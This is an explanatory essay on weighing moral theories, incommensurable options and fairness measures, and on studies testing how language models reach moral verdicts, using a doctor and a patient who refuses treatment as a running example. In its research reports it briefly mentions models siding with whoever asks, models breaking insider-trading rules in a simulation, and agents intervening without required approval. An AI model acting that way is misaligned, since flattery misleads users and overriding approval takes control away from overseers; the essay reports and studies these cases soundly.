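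If someone doubles the scores of the view against pressing, the average becomes 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 20 = −4, and the system recommends accepting, even though the doctor's two moral views and her confidence in them have not changed. Replacing −10 with any figure below about −13.3 would reverse the advice.

Some philosophers conclude that comparisons between moral theories are meaningless. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people make them all the time. For example, it makes sense to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count still agree about humans, so the value of saving a human life can serve as their common unit. If the doctor's two views differed only in how much a frightened man's refusal counts, anything they agreed on could also serve as a common unit.

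Other pairs of theories have no such common ground. MacAskill and colleagues admit that nobody has an intuition about whether killing one person to save fifty matters more under a theory of rights or under utilitarianism. Comparing even closely related theories can cause problems. MacAskill and colleagues cite an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. On what looks like the natural comparison, someone unsure whether total or average happiness matters should support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident that average happiness is what matters.

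Some moral theories may not give actions numerical scores. Kant ranked murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. Combining ethical theories has become popular among researchers who try to make AI systems act on human values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) warns them against picking suitable features out of a theory without considering how they fit into its wider reasoning. A "Kantian" score of −10 seems to be a feature separated from its theory in this way.

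### Letting theories vote

When moral theories rank options without scoring them, MacAskill and colleagues treat the theories as voters and weight each vote by the credence one has in that theory. They prefer the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option gains one point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it. One then multiplies these points by the credence in that theory and adds up each option's results across all the theories.

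They illustrate this with a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit, and she has credence in three theories:

| Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | convict | retrial | acquit |
| 0.34 | retrial | acquit | convict |
| 0.31 | acquit | retrial | convict |

If the judge follows the moral theory she thinks is most likely, she convicts an innocent man. Under the Borda rule, a retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60, so she orders a retrial. This seems a sensible compromise, since every theory ranks a retrial first or second.

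With only two options, accepting the patient's refusal scores 0.2 and pressing him scores −0.2. A third option is to lie to him about the danger of the infection. On the view that puts his autonomy first, lying is the worst option. On the view that puts his life first, pressing him honestly is best, but lying is still better than letting him die. Adding this option changes the scores to 0.8 for pressing, 0.4 for accepting and −1.2 for lying, so the system switches from accepting to pressing because of an option it would never recommend.

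MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the Borda rule is sensitive to how one lists the options. Other voting rules have other faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which rules out switches like this.

When theories have scores but no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues would first rescale them so that every theory's scores have the same spread. Rescaling over only the two options on the ward would give each view the same gap between pressing the patient and accepting his refusal. The doctor would then follow the more probable view and accept the refusal, whereas with the original scores she should press him.

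In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain. The 40 delegates who care most about saving the patient could offer the other 60 their support on another issue, such as privacy, in return for a second conversation. This would let the stakes count without anyone having to specify a common unit. Eckersley objects that a parliament still contains a version of the exchange-rate problem. The system's designer would have to decide how much support on privacy one conversation is worth, or write bargaining rules that decide it.

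### When neither option is better

A doctor who is sure of her moral view may still find it hard to set a weight. Suppose she thinks the patient's autonomy and his life both matter a great deal. After careful thought, she doesn't believe that pressing him is better than accepting his refusal, or that it is worse. She might conclude that the two options are equally good.

Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang developed the small-improvement argument, which tests this conclusion. Suppose a quiet room becomes free, where a second conversation would distress the patient slightly less. Pressing him there is better than pressing him on the open ward. If pressing him on the ward were exactly as good as accepting his refusal, pressing him in the quiet room would have to be better than accepting it. But the doctor doesn't think the quieter room makes pressing him the better option, so the original options weren't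 equally good.

No single score can represent this pattern. Such a score, *f*, would give every option a number, with higher numbers for better options and the same number for equally good ones. Neither pressing on the ward nor accepting is better than the other, so they must have the same number. Pressing in the quiet room must have a higher number than pressing on the ward, and so a higher number than accepting. But pressing in the quiet room is not better than accepting, so no such *f* exists.

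Raz, a legal philosopher, took this pattern as the mark of incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for two values. On his view, there is no rational ranking of such options. Chang thinks that they can be compared, and that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues that bullying the patient for hours would plainly be worse than accepting his refusal. We can then imagine improving the bullying a little at a time until it becomes a decent conversation. Chang thinks that a tiny improvement can't turn two comparable options into incomparable ones, so the decent conversation must still be comparable with accepting. Critics distrust this argument because it resembles the old one that removing one grain at a time can never turn a heap into something else.

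Another possibility is that one option is better and the doctor doesn't know which. Chang answers with cases where ignorance is an unlikely explanation. A person can taste coffee and tea, prefer neither, and still prefer neither after someone makes the coffee slightly more fragrant, even though she is in a good position to know which she likes better. John Broome suggests instead that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so some cases have no definite answer. The small-improvement argument can't by itself decide between these accounts, but on every account except ignorance, a program that gives each option one exact score misrepresents the choice.

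### More than one number

A program could keep a separate score for each value, in a list called a vector. Pressing is then better than accepting only if it scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. In the patient's case, pressing scores better on harm and benefit but worse on autonomy, so neither option is better. A quiet room raises pressing's autonomy score, but still neither option is better. The vector therefore reproduces the pattern, but far too often. Waking a sleeping patient to give him a life-saving drug he has already agreed to take would also count as neither better nor worse than letting him sleep, because it slightly disturbs him.

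Charisi and colleagues describe an agent that avoids such gaps by ranking all its principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", in order of importance. It can then rank the options by comparing their vectors in that order. But if harm comes first, even the smallest difference in harm decides the case, so a quieter room could decide it by making the conversation slightly less harmful.

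Intervals are less strict. The program might score pressing between −3 and 8 and accepting between 0 and 5, and rank one option above the other only if its lowest score is above the other's highest. These intervals overlap, so neither option ranks higher. The quiet room might raise the interval for pressing to between −2.9 and 8.1, which still overlaps with the interval for accepting. But it also overlaps with the old interval for pressing, so the program can't rank pressing in a quiet room above pressing on the open ward.

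A set of utility functions does better. Each function gives every option a score, and one option is better than another only if it scores higher on every function. Let *w* be the number of points of harm or benefit that one point of autonomy is worth, so that each value of *w* gives a different function. On MedEthEx's separate scores for harm and benefit, pressing the patient scores 8 − 3*w* points more than accepting the refusal if the refusal is fully autonomous. Suppose the hospital's ethicists think that any *w* from 1 to 5 is reasonable. The difference then ranges from +5 to −7, so neither option is better. If pressing in the quiet room reduces the loss of autonomy by 0.1, the difference ranges from +5.1 to −6.5. Neither pressing there nor accepting the refusal is better, but pressing in the quiet room is better than pressing on the ward for every *w*. Waking the patient who agreed to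 the drug is also better than letting him sleep if the loss of autonomy is small enough.

The ethicists now face the difficult choice of where to end the set. If they stop at 2.6, pressing is better on every function. If they go up to 2.7, neither option is better. Probably no one could defend that boundary to one decimal place. But the ethicists only need to agree on a range, which is easier than agreeing on a single weight, and the program shows when the answer depends on which weight in the range is used.

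### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

Eckersley reaches a similar recommendation from a different kind of conflict, in which several plausible demands form a circle. His clearest example, which he takes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, is about whole populations:

1. Some very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Adding people with lives worth living, while also making everyone else happier, does not make things worse.
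3. For an unequal population with enough badly off people in it, an equal population of the same size, a little above the worst off, is at least as good.
4. Making everyone in an equal population happier makes it better.

The argument starts with the very happy population. The first step makes its members happier still and adds a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The second gives everyone the same level of welfare, slightly above that of the added people, and the third makes everyone a tiny bit happier. None of these steps makes things worse, and the last one makes them better. But the result is a huge population with lives barely worth living, which by the first demand can't be better than the population at the start. So no complete ranking of the populations can meet all four demands.

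He proposes that a high-stakes system, such as one that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests, should have an explicitly uncertain objective. One way to do this is to use a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that at least two of the demands must be uncertain. If the system leaves only one comparison in the circle open, the others together imply an answer to it, and that answer contradicts the remaining demand.

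The other way is to give probabilities to rankings, for example 0.7 that A is better than B and 0.3 that B is better. Eckersley proves that with *n* demands in a circle, at least one has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated. This is because every complete ranking violates at least one demand, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and can't all be below 1/*n*. At least one of the four demands about populations therefore has a 25 per cent chance or more of being violated.

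These theorems apply only to circles. The conflict on the ward has two options and no circle, so the theorems don't show that its objective must be uncertain. Eckersley conjectures that similar impossibility results hold for competing goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. In the patient's case, the small-improvement argument is the better reason for leaving the options unranked.

Eckersley also thinks that people who can't say which of two actions is better may be torn between objectives that can't be traded off. A system that asks them during training usually treats their answer as meaning that they don't know or that the actions are about equally good. A single probability can't show the difference, because 0.5 can mean either exact equality or complete uncertainty. A designer could distinguish equality from conflict by slightly improving one action and asking again. The improvement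 should settle the matter if the person thought the actions were equal, but it probably won't if she was torn.

### What to do with unranked options

A system that leaves pressing and accepting unranked has described the doctor's problem fairly, but she still has to decide what to do. Eckersley lists some possibilities: do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search harder for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He says none is ideal.

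On the ward, doing nothing means accepting the man's refusal. Searching harder for other options is often the best advice, because the doctor may find that he would talk to a pharmacist or take a different antibiotic. Asking a human is sensible for a program, but here the human is the doctor, who consulted the program because she was unsure.

Treating unranked options as equally good can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the doctor plans to talk to the man in the quiet room. She switches to accepting his refusal, since neither option is better, and later to pressing him on the open ward, since neither of those is better either. Each change looked harmless, but her final plan is plainly worse than her first. A program could avoid this by recording the options it has turned down and never settling on something worse than one of them.

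Eckersley suggests that a system using probabilities take the action most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Somebody has to set that margin. If the system gives a probability of 0.6 that accepting is better than pressing, accepting leads by 0.2. The system would then advise the doctor to accept if the margin were 0.1, but would ask her if it were 0.3.

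Chang thinks that someone whose options are on a par can commit herself to one of them, and so give herself a reason she did not have before. A doctor who commits herself to persuading the man takes on, for instance, coming back tomorrow if he still says no, whereas a random draw between the options involves no such commitment.

### A conflict between measures of fairness

People can also use numbers to prove that two reasonable demands are incompatible. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that some American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been classed as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova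 showed in 2017 why both statements could be true.

The conflict can arise on the ward as well. Suppose a program flags refusals that seem to rest on a mistake, so that a doctor will talk to the patient again. Let *p* be the base rate, the proportion of refusals that really rest on a mistake. Three other numbers describe how well the program does:

- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of flagged refusals that really rest on a mistake.
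- FNR, the false negative rate, is the proportion of mistaken refusals that the program misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the proportion of patients who had properly made up their minds but whom the program flags anyway.

Chouldechova's equation connects them:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Imagine that half the refusals rest on a mistake among patients who need an interpreter, but only a fifth among other patients. The program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups. For every 1,000 refusals in each group, the results are:

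| | Need an interpreter | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken refusals | 500 | 200 |
| Mistaken refusals that the program flags | 400 | 160 |
| Properly considered refusals | 500 | 800 |
| Properly considered refusals that the program flags | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A flag is right four times out of five in both groups. But among patients who have properly made up their minds, those who need an interpreter are four times as likely as those who don't to face a doctor who wants to change their decision. A patient who needs an interpreter could reasonably call this unfair.

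The hospital can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. If it wants a rate of 0.05 for both groups and keeps the PPV at 0.8, the program can flag only 100 of the 500 mistaken refusals among patients who need an interpreter, so it misses 400 people who might die of a misunderstanding. The hospital could instead equalise the rates without helping anyone, by raising the rate for the other patients to 0.20 and keeping the FNR at 0.2. The program would then wrongly flag 160 of them, and half of its flags in that group would be wrong.

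The equation doesn't determine which measure to give up. Equal predictive value matters to the doctor, who needs to know how far to trust a flag, while equal false positive rates matter to patients who don't want to be pressed. Hedden argued in 2021 that most of the usual statistical measures are not requirements of fairness. The exception is calibration within groups, which means that a given risk score corresponds to the same actual frequency in every group. If he is right, an unequal false positive rate is not in itself unfair. But he had to argue for this philosophically, using examples of predictions that seem perfectly fair but produce unequal error rates.

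Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result at about the same time as Chouldechova and noted that the conflict disappears if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Perfect prediction is unlikely, but the hospital may be able to change the base rates. If more patients who need an interpreter have one at their first conversation, fewer of them will refuse treatment because of a misunderstanding.

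## How language models reach moral verdicts, and how well they do

The doctor could also describe her patient to a language model in her own words and ask whether she should talk to him again. She wouldn't have to score his autonomy or choose a weight, because the model can process her description of his dead friend and his fear as ordinary text.

In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put Delphi online, a language model trained on the Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million verdicts on everyday situations. They published a journal version of the study in 2025. Given a short description of a situation, Delphi returned a short verdict, which could change with context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child wrong, although nobody had written a rule about bears. But when a visitor asked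 whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy, the verdict was that they should.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Delphi handled small changes of context better than earlier models did. Critics objected that its data came from a narrow group of people, and that its builders presented it as a future source of moral verdicts when it only summarised what that group thought. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare such a program to one that predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. Even if its predictions were perfect, it would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. The comparison is slightly unfair, since arithmetic has answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and ethicists do treat considered opinions as evidence. Still, unlike a person, a system that only predicts common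 opinions can't detect when one of them is mistaken.

### From the next word to a verdict

A language model is a neural network whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, usually run to billions and in some models to a trillion or more. Given a text, it calculates a score *z* for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*w*) = exp(*z*<sub>*w*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*v*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*v*</sub>/*T*).

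The sum covers all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a vast collection of books, web pages and forum posts. People who write about frightened patients often go on to mention the right to refuse treatment, so the model tends to mention it too when given the doctor's description.

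A model trained only to predict text might follow the doctor's question with four more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper, instead of giving advice. Developers therefore ask human raters which of two answers they prefer, over many pairs, and fit a second model, the reward model, to these preferences. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. Under this model, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + exp(*r*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>)). Developers then train the language model further so that its answers earn higher scores.

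Training on human ratings gives a model the raters' moral views and also their liking for agreement. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, cite a study in which models judged everyday quarrels and, in nearly half the cases, affirmed whichever side was asking. When raters disagree for reasons that the data don't record, training also settles the disagreement without anyone noticing. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, cite an earlier result that training then combines the raters' preferences as a Borda vote would.

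Written principles can replace some of the raters. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and a model then picks the answer in each pair that fits the principles better. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. The model produces this passage token by token like any other text, but everything in it affects the probabilities of what follows. If the passage mentions that the friend may have had an allergy, advice to ask about the friend becomes more likely. OpenAI has trained some of its models to recall the relevant parts of the company's written policies as they reason. The written reasoning may or may not be the real basis of the verdict.

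### What the probabilities measure

Suppose the doctor asks for one word, and the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "press" a probability of 0.4. The 0.6 is the probability that the model will write "accept" after this exact text. It isn't the share of people who favour accepting or a credence that accepting is right.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the probability of "accept" to 0.88, even though the scores are the same and there is no new reason to accept. In a simulated insider-trading test by Libert and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 per cent of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3 per cent at 0.6.

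The form of the question matters too. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" directly. They had to add up the probabilities of variants with a small letter, a leading space or brackets, and they asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. A person's belief that theft is wrong is not divided among different ways of writing the answer. A model will also give "wrong" a high probability as the next word after "My grandfather thought that divorce was", but that probability is not a verdict on divorce.

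Researchers can test whether a model's probabilities should be treated as credences by asking it factual questions. About 70 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 should be correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 came close to this on a set of exam questions before preference training and did worse afterwards. Researchers can't run the same test on moral questions because there is no agreed set of correct answers.

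One could argue that a credence is only a stable disposition, so a model has one if its answers stay the same when the wording changes and fit its answers to related questions. That seems a fair standard, and a model could meet it. But a doctor who is 60 per cent confident that she should accept a patient's refusal gives the same advice each time someone asks her, whereas a program that draws its answer at random with those odds would advise about four doctors in ten to press the patient.

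### Rules or judgement in the developers' documents

Developers who write principles for a model have to decide how far to rely on rules. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic mostly prefers the activity of judging. It grants that rules are predictable and hard for a manipulative user to argue away. But rules can't anticipate every situation, so the company chiefly explains its reasons and tries to cultivate good values, while keeping a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to make weapons that could kill very large numbers of people.

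Anthropic argues that if developers train a model to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their feelings, even when this does the person no good, the model may learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. The training examples fit both lessons, as they did for Wittgenstein's pupil. The same problem arises with values, since a model taught to "care about the patient" through examples may learn something slightly different.

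OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, relies more than Anthropic does on an order of authority. OpenAI's rules come before the instructions of a business that uses the model, which come before the user's. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that a business or a user can change. The two companies differ in emphasis, since Anthropic also ranks the parties and OpenAI also leaves much to the model's discretion.

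There is little evidence on which approach works better. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) reports more than 600 simulations with four models, in which ten copies of a model talked to one another under growing social pressure. The copies were given no ethical instructions, bare rules, the same rules with reasons, or a description of themselves as capable of ethical reflection. In models that showed little deliberation, the form of the instruction didn't change how much they deliberated. In models that showed more, giving reasons and describing the model as capable of ethical reflection had opposite effects. Fukui measured deliberation by counting phrases such as "from her perspective", which a model can produce without considering anyone's perspective, and gave the instructions in the prompt rather than in training. The study therefore provides little evidence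 about constitutions, though it does cast doubt on the assumption that a more sophisticated instruction always helps.

### Performance and competence

Julia Haas, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and her colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that most tests of language models measure moral performance, the production of acceptable verdicts, but that people need to know about moral competence, the capacity to reach such verdicts for morally relevant reasons. A model could earn high marks for performance and still fail in a case unlike those in the test.

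They name three obstacles. The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable capacity for it. Medical ethics textbooks include many cases of patients who refuse treatment, so a good answer about this one may only repeat what the textbooks say. Moral multidimensionality means that a verdict usually depends on many considerations at once, and a small change in the case can alter which of them matter. A model that judges the religious patient's case well may therefore still misjudge the case of the man whose friend died. Moral pluralism means that acceptable answers differ between cultures and settings, so testers can't mark answers against a single key.

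Competence in this sense doesn't require consciousness, but the verdict must depend on the right things. Testers can look for this from outside the model by checking whether it finds the relevant facts for itself, whether its verdict changes when those facts change, and whether the verdict stays the same when only the wording changes.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethics of language models. The vast majority used ready-made cases with the morally relevant features already identified, and many graded the models mainly on whether their verdicts matched a supposedly correct answer.

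### Finding what matters in a case

Kilov and colleagues describe how the writer of a test case makes it much easier to judge by leaving out irrelevant details, choosing verbs such as "steal" or "save", and ending with a question that forces a choice. Readers then assume that every remaining detail matters. The story of the man with the infection has the same fault, because on a real ward the friend's death might be half a sentence in the nursing notes, between a complaint about the food and a request for a different pillow.

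In their experiments, the researchers asked for five things: the morally relevant features of a case, the importance of each, the reason it matters, an overall conclusion, and any further information worth having. In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public answered 12 cases from published datasets. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers without being told to look for machine-written ones, and the researchers turned these choices into a score for each system, using the same formula that links a reward model's scores to raters' preferences.

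No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and several did better. GPT-4o had the largest advantage in identifying relevant features, with a score of 0.33 against 0 for the human answers. This is a modest advantage, equivalent to winning about 58 per cent of comparisons.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, meaning it would win about 41 per cent of comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.21 and DeepSeek V3 scored −0.14. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or drawing conclusions, and Gemini was better at identifying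 what further information was needed.

This fits what McDowell and Graff would expect, because the models lost ground at the part of the task that McDowell compares to perception. But the experiment has weaknesses. GPT-4o helped to rewrite the cases and was among the models that did not fall behind. The cases and most of the assessors' home countries changed between the two experiments along with the clutter, so the clutter may not explain the whole reversal. The second experiment also added professional philosophers, who did no better than the public. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with such cases, or ordinary assessors can't recognise the help it gives. If they can't, their view of the models is less informative too.

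### Grading the reasons

For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria in advance for judging a language model's answers to 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. For the man with the infection, "asks what the patient believes killed his friend" might have a weight of +3, and "suggests exaggerating the danger" a weight of −3. Another language model then checks each answer against the criteria.

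The researchers mainly graded the reasoning that models write before answering. On average, 14 models met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but 48 per cent of those about logical process, such as making reasonable trade-offs between conflicting considerations. Larger models were often no better than smaller ones from the same company, and scores in mathematics and coding did not predict scores on moral reasoning. The researchers also asked models to reason within a named moral theory on a separate set of 150 cases. The models averaged about 65 per cent on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning and 58 per cent on Aristotle's virtue ethics.

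These marks look less poor when compared with what people score. Experts wrote answers of about 500 words to 30 of the cases, and their best efforts averaged 0.53 for one conclusion and 0.55 for the opposite one. Comparing these figures with the models' percentages is risky because the description of the scoring and the published formula imply different scales. Depending on which scale is right, the experts missed roughly a quarter to a half of what other experts had considered important.

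Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that the test was unfair to the models. The philosophers had drawn up lists of everything a good analysis might mention, while the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task and measured how much of the human lists the models' own lists covered in 100 cases:

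| Model | Coverage by the model's list (%) | Score of its open answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The last four are small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary desktop computer. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even these have enough moral knowledge to identify most of what matters. That may well be true, since any large part of the web used to train a model contains a great deal about promises, harm and consent.

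But a measure that ranks an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 Pro may reflect something less impressive than moral insight. These lists contain many general points, such as "considers the patient's autonomy", that apply to hundreds of cases. The grader also only had to decide whether the point behind each human criterion appeared somewhere in the model's list. One could test this by grading a model's list against the human criteria for a different dilemma. If it still covered 60 or 70 per cent of them, most of the coverage would come from knowing what ethical analyses usually include.

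Even a perfect list of considerations would leave much of the problem unsolved. The lists for the religious patient and the man whose friend died could be the same, and the doctor might still have to treat the two people differently. In the open answers, where a model has to select and connect considerations, the small models scored 10 to 18 points lower than the large ones.

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. When they had models rewrite these criteria in more general terms, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3, which shows that the original wording caused some of the low marks. The rewriting also made the test easier for all the models. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0, less than a point behind GPT-5.4, so the revised test hardly distinguishes between the two.

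Zhu and Lazar's claim that models think of more than people do needs similar care. The models' lists contained 5,748 points missing from the human lists, which in turn contained 2,542 points missing from the models'. But the largest group of the models' extra points, 2,559 of them, was given a label that includes "practical wisdom" and covers matters such as balanced framing and linking the reasoning to the conclusion. These have little to do with Aristotle's practical wisdom. Zhu and Lazar concede that advice about how to reason may not count as a moral consideration, and that a model could do well on their test and still fail in a messier setting.

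### The same case in different words

A competent adviser's verdict should not depend on whether the person asking writes "passed away" or "died". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether language models meet this standard, using 2,939 real quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a model alter each post in 11 ways without changing the conflict, and collected 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5.

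Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, because the models gave a different verdict in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when given the identical post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent. Some of those changes may not be mistakes, because a first-person account gives some evidence about the narrator's honesty and remorse, and a neutral report removes it. The effect of the instructions is harder to defend. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, the models gave matching verdicts only about two-thirds of the time.

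Shaw and colleagues added material that should make no difference at all. Before each moral question they placed a short story or a picture with no bearing on it, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They borrowed the idea from psychology, where some experiments suggest that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. (Critics have questioned experiments of this kind.)

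In cases with a clearly right answer, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B gave to the right action by more than 30 percentage points on average. But this is one very small model, and pleasant and neutral stories also disrupted its judgements. With GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, the stories had no significant effect on two of the three sets of questions. A fall in probability may not change the verdict, since a model that goes from 0.95 to 0.65 still favours the same answer. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect. Letting one model reason first reduced it but did not remove it.

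Libert and colleagues studied what models do when they have to act. They tested whether a model follows a coherent policy, leaving aside which action is right. Each of nine models played an agent in three simulated jobs. In one, it monitored a chemical leak and could intervene without waiting for the required approval. In another, it could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it could answer a customer's question about data or, as its employer preferred, send him a link. Every scenario came in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, set for instance by raising the price. Further versions added facts that made one action plainly better for everybody. Each model went through 10,500 trials.

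The researchers scored each model on four properties:

- stability, meaning that its choices stay the same when only the wording changes
- monotonicity, meaning that its choices don't swing back and forth as the stakes rise
- decisiveness, meaning that it doesn't choose as if by tossing a coin
- Pareto viability, meaning that it takes an option that everyone involved prefers and the authorities permit

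Decisiveness, for example, is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the five levels, where *p* is how often the model takes the action. It is 0 for a model that acts half the time, 0.64 for one that acts 90 per cent of the time, and 1 for one that always or never acts.

Changing only the wording shifted how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by as much as 99 percentage points, the largest shift for any model. With the same facts and stakes, it almost always acted after one wording and almost never after another. The other models' largest shifts ranged from 46 to 97 points. Each of these figures is the most extreme of the 15 shifts measured for that model, and Sonnet had the third-best overall score. Sonnet also recommended the expensive plan in 96 per cent of trials at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest, roughly as a considerate salesman would. Such a sharp change may explain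 some of the extreme shifts, because near the point where a model switches its answer, a small effect from the wording could change almost every response.

The results also varied by job. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall score of 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the data question, where six of the nine models answered almost at random. Sonnet was perfectly decisive about the data question because it always disclosed the information. But it often still disclosed it when the company had said that its documents contained errors and the customer had said he would rather read the policy online. In Beiner's terms, it failed to detect that its habit no longer fitted the case.

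These scores measure coherence, which rigid systems achieve most easily. Llama 3.3 scored perfectly on the chemical leak, where several models deferred to the engineer whatever the stakes. MedEthEx would be perfectly stable too, since it doesn't take the doctor's wording as input. Libert and colleagues accept this, describe their four properties as a minimum, and warn that training models to meet them might produce rigid rule-following. Their results do show that a hospital that tested a model on one description of one patient would learn very little about how it would respond to the next description.

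### High-minded reasons

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspected that models had learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, they gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Kohlberg had sorted people's reasons into six stages, from fear of punishment through respect for rules to universal principles.

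Language models acting as judges placed 86 per cent of the answers in the two highest stages, compared with the paper's estimate of about 20 per cent for human adults. The stage barely changed with the dilemma or the type of prompt. Some models, chiefly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, also appealed to universal principles but then chose actions that the researchers associated with a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern moral ventriloquism.

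The gap between reasons and choices would be important if it were real, but the method makes it hard to be sure. Kohlberg's stages depended on the reason and not the choice, so someone at any of the six stages can decide that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't. An action therefore has no stage to compare with the stage of the reason given for it. Reasons and choices were in fact fairly closely associated across all the models.

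The models' high stage scores are even weaker evidence of moral reasoning. Raters tend to reward talk of rights and dignity, and Kohlberg's top stages consist of such talk, as the researchers acknowledge. A model trained to write like a thoughtful adult would score highly whether or not it reasoned like one. The study gives good reason not to be impressed by lofty language, but it doesn't establish that the models lack moral reasoning.

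### How the findings fit together

A model that can list nearly all the considerations the philosophers raised may still give opposite verdicts on the same patient when he is described differently. Suppose it advises one doctor to accept the patient's refusal and another to press him to reconsider, carefully discussing autonomy in the first answer and fear in the second. Both answers would score highly on MoReBench, which is designed so that good reasoning can earn the same score for either conclusion. Libert and colleagues would record the change in verdict as a failure of stability.

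If the two options are on a par, as Chang thinks some are, neither answer has to be wrong. But the choice would then depend on how a doctor phrased her question, and nobody could offer that to the patient as a reason. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts changed most often in morally ambiguous cases, where people are most likely to need advice.

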